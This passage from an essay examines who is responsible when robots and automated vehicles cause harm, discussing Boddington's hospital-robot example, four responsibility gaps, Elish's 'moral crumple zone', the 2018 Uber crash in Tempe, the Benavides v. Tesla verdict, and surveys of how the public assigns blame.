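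The comparison with bridges is sensible, but it relies on someone having already decided what counts as reasonable care. Engineers have had centuries to work that out for bridges and much less time for robots.

### Robots in place of responsible people

Boddington draws a conclusion from Principle 2 of the EPSRC Principles that its drafters did not: every time a robot, even one that doesn't learn, takes over a person's job, a machine that can't be responsible replaces someone who could be. That person's responsibility then moves to other people, or everyone overlooks it.

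Boddington's main setting is a hospital ward. If a healthcare assistant forgets to give a patient a drink, that is a failure of diligence, but if a robot fails to do so, the staff may regard it as a problem with operating the equipment. Managers' work can become a technical matter in the same way, which may change whose job carries more status.

A robot can also cause harm by working well. Boddington imagines one that helps frail patients drink without spilling drinks or scalding anyone. Because the patients drink more, some wet their beds, and staff fit catheters. Some of those patients become permanently incontinent and need specialist accommodation, so they stay in hospital longer. Others fall on the way to the toilet. Neither the robot nor anyone on the ward has made an obvious mistake.

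The assistant who used to bring the drinks might have noticed, because that assistant also saw which patients were unsteady on their feet. Boddington points out that managers may not know about such tasks, because low-paid staff do them and no audit records them. She wants robot makers and hospital staff to test robots together on the ward, and she doubts that it is realistic to name one responsible person, as Principle 5 requires.

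That last objection is only partly fair, since Principle 5 was meant to give people a place to start asking questions, not to identify a single culprit. But a name on a register would be little use here, because somebody has to study the ward before the robot arrives. If nobody has that duty, people will see the harm as bad luck.

### Four gaps and their remedies

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of several gaps, and that this gap existed before learning machines. Large organisations have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little, each with a decent excuse. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and AI makes it worse.

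| Gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody can fairly be blamed | A crash that no driver, programmer or regulator could individually have prevented | Make sure that at least one person knows the system's limits and their own duty |
| Moral accountability: people can't explain their actions to each other | A doctor can't tell a patient why an AI system made a diagnosis | Systems that users understand, and workplaces where people discuss them |
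| Public accountability: officials can't explain decisions to citizens | A private contractor's software wrongly denies someone welfare benefits | Officials who understand the software and have to answer for it |
| Active responsibility: people don't see or fulfil their duty to prevent harm | A manager considers only how convenient a product is | Training, professional culture and time to consider other people's interests |

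The division is useful because fixing one gap can leave the others open. Under compulsory insurance, the blind man is paid but may never learn why the accident happened. An event recorder may show why the robot didn't slow down without making its designers more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on new law or new technology alone, including software that produces explanations of its own decisions.

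Their reply to Matthias is that knowing you can't predict a machine is itself relevant to whether you can be blamed for what it does. A military commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable, deploys it anyway and kills civilians can be blamed, even if no expert can explain what the weapon did. So can the head of a car company who approves a vehicle for public roads without being able to predict its behaviour. This seems to me the best answer to Matthias, because somebody can be blamed even if everything he says about learning machines is true.

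Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would keep such people available by designing for "meaningful human control". The whole system, including the people in it, has to respond to the reasons that matter, such as a pedestrian's safety. Each of its important actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and knew that others could hold them responsible. The delivery robot's company would appoint someone to approve what the robots learn before it spreads to the fleet. That person would need enough time and authority to refuse, because otherwise the company would only have appointed someone to take the blame.

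### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this danger the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it. The operator had little power to prevent the failure but was the last person to touch the controls.

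Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The flight's autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the surprised crew had to fly the aircraft by hand. Research on takeover times shows why people in that position often do badly.

Believing in a responsibility gap can lead someone to excuse people who deserve blame. A moral crumple zone is the opposite error, in which the blame falls on someone who deserves little of it. Both can happen in the same case if the designers say nobody could have predicted what the machine would do and the operator has no such excuse.

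### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movements each time the classification changed. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once a collision was imminent, the software delayed braking for a second, which Uber intended as a way to avoid needless emergency stops. Volvo had equipped the car with its own automatic braking, but Uber disabled it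 whenever the test software was driving.

Vasquez was supposed to make up for these weaknesses. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. According to the NTSB, Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, mostly at a phone that was streaming a television show. In 2019 the agency gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of safety drivers and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which it attributed to a weak safety culture. Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's choice of where to cross were further factors.

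Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor concluded that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the legal process relied on too narrow an idea of control, in which the person in control is whoever is nearest to the wheel.

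Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She could probably have stopped or steered away if she had been watching the road, which was her job. But Uber had given her the dull task of supervising, at night, a car that usually needed no help, and had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. Inattention was predictable under those conditions, and Uber could have detected it, because a camera in the car was filming her. It was reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible, but it seems wrong that nobody who designed the arrangement was charged.

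The Rules explain why her guilt does not excuse Uber. Both could have prevented the death, and neither one's responsibility reduces the other's.

No responsibility gap appears in this case either. The NTSB listed ordinary failures, such as poor risk assessment, rather than unexpected behavior that the machine had learned on the road.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury in Florida divided the blame differently. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to pay attention throughout. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

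Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault, and pointed out that his foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. McGee said he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal.

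The driver could have become a moral crumple zone, absorbing all the blame, but the jury assigned part of it to Tesla. He still got twice Tesla's share, which seems about right for someone who looked away from the road while pressing the accelerator. One verdict doesn't establish a trend, and two California juries had cleared Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

Liability also differs from moral responsibility in how these percentages work. When a court divides compensatory damages, the shares must add up to 100 percent, so every point that Tesla's lawyers moved to McGee would have saved the company more than a million dollars. This gives companies a financial reason to create crumple zones. If The Rules are right, moral responsibility has no fixed total. The punitive damages are closer to that view, because the jury imposed them for Tesla's own conduct and did not reduce them to reflect McGee's.

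### Whom the public blames

Juries consist of ordinary people, so how ordinary people assign blame matters. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) reports the iRobotSurgeon survey, which ran online throughout 2020 and collected 2,191 complete responses from 78 countries. The survey described five operations involving robots in which a patient was harmed, and respondents chose who was most responsible: the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or someone else.

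| What happened | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| During an operation that a surgeon performs by remote control, a major blood vessel is cut | Surgeon, 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope misinforms the surgeon about the position of a blood vessel | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
| A robot misplaces a screw in a patient's spine, although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
| A robot replaces a hip as planned under a surgeon's supervision, but the pain gets worse | Surgeon, 45.6% |
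| A robot performs a cancer operation that it invented and can't manage a complication | Manufacturer, 36.7%; surgeon, 33.4%; hospital, 23.3% |

In the last case the surgeon only referred the patient, yet a third of respondents held the surgeon most responsible. Jamjoom and colleagues take this as support for the idea of a moral crumple zone, but the support is limited. When the telescope gave false information, most people blamed the manufacturer, even though a human surgeon was holding the instruments. Respondents seem to have blamed the surgeon more often when the description mentioned no clear malfunction, as in the hip operation, where the surgeon had also recommended the procedure. If so, a good event recorder would protect operators, because it can show that the machine malfunctioned.

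Respondents could name only one party, so the survey can't show how many would have divided the blame. Those who chose "someone else" could add a comment, and in 308 of the 10,955 answers (under 3%) they wrote that nobody was responsible. More might have said so if the survey had offered it as an option, but few people seem to reach Matthias's conclusion unprompted. The sample contained too many men, highly educated people and people with medical training to represent the public, and healthcare workers were somewhat more likely than others to blame the surgeon.

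Jamjoom and colleagues cite two experiments that help explain the pattern. Awad and colleagues found that when a person and a machine share control of a car and both make a mistake, people blame the human driver more than the machine. Kim and Hinds found that people blamed the humans involved less when an autonomous robot's decision-making was more transparent.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia found a third possible target for blame, the victim. In an online survey, they asked 826 people about a driverless train that was about to hit five people on the track but could switch to a side track, where it would kill one. Only 37% wanted it to switch. In an earlier study by another researcher, about 90% approved of a human bystander diverting a train in the same situation. Many respondents to the driverless train survey insisted that an automated train should be able to stop.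 Others blamed the people on the track for being there. The researchers found no such blame in a separate survey of 73 people about the human version.

They then asked five university classes who was responsible when a driverless car accidentally killed a child. Most students blamed a human, even though the question called the death an accident, which made "nobody" an easy answer. The two most popular answers both blamed the child's parents or guardians, and one of them also mentioned the child and the car's maker.

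These results are weak. The classes were small and differed considerably from one another, and respondents could see and endorse earlier answers, so popular answers tended to attract more votes. The driverless train and the human version were also compared using different surveys answered by different people. Still, the researchers noticed that if people firmly believe some human must be responsible, and no driver is available, they may blame the person who was hit. The principle that humans, not robots, are responsible was supposed to protect that person, but this also requires identifying the humans who made the decisions.

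### What responsibility includes

Specialists have trouble with that step too. In *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, a report on a 2023 seminar, Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues write that researchers often demand responsibility in robotics, but that there is sometimes "little agreement on what responsibility here comprises".

In their road map, Araiza-Illan and colleagues treat responsible robotics as a matter of human responsibility, not the robot's. They list six kinds of responsibility: role-based, professional, moral, legal, social and environmental. Most of these are duties to behave properly before any harm occurs, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call active responsibility. People could agree on all six and still disagree about whom to blame for the blind man's injuries, especially as Araiza-Illan and colleagues leave legal questions aside.

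Its treatment of accountability is more practical. Araiza-Illan and colleagues want to be able to trace every decision and change to a specific person or organisation, from the first design to maintenance years later. An independent organisation should check the robot before release. The maker should also establish who may alter its hardware or software afterwards, and should avoid risky changes to its behaviour. For the delivery robot that learned not to slow down, a record of these decisions would show who switched on learning in the street and who approved the result. If nobody had approved it, the record would show that too, and the company would have to explain why.
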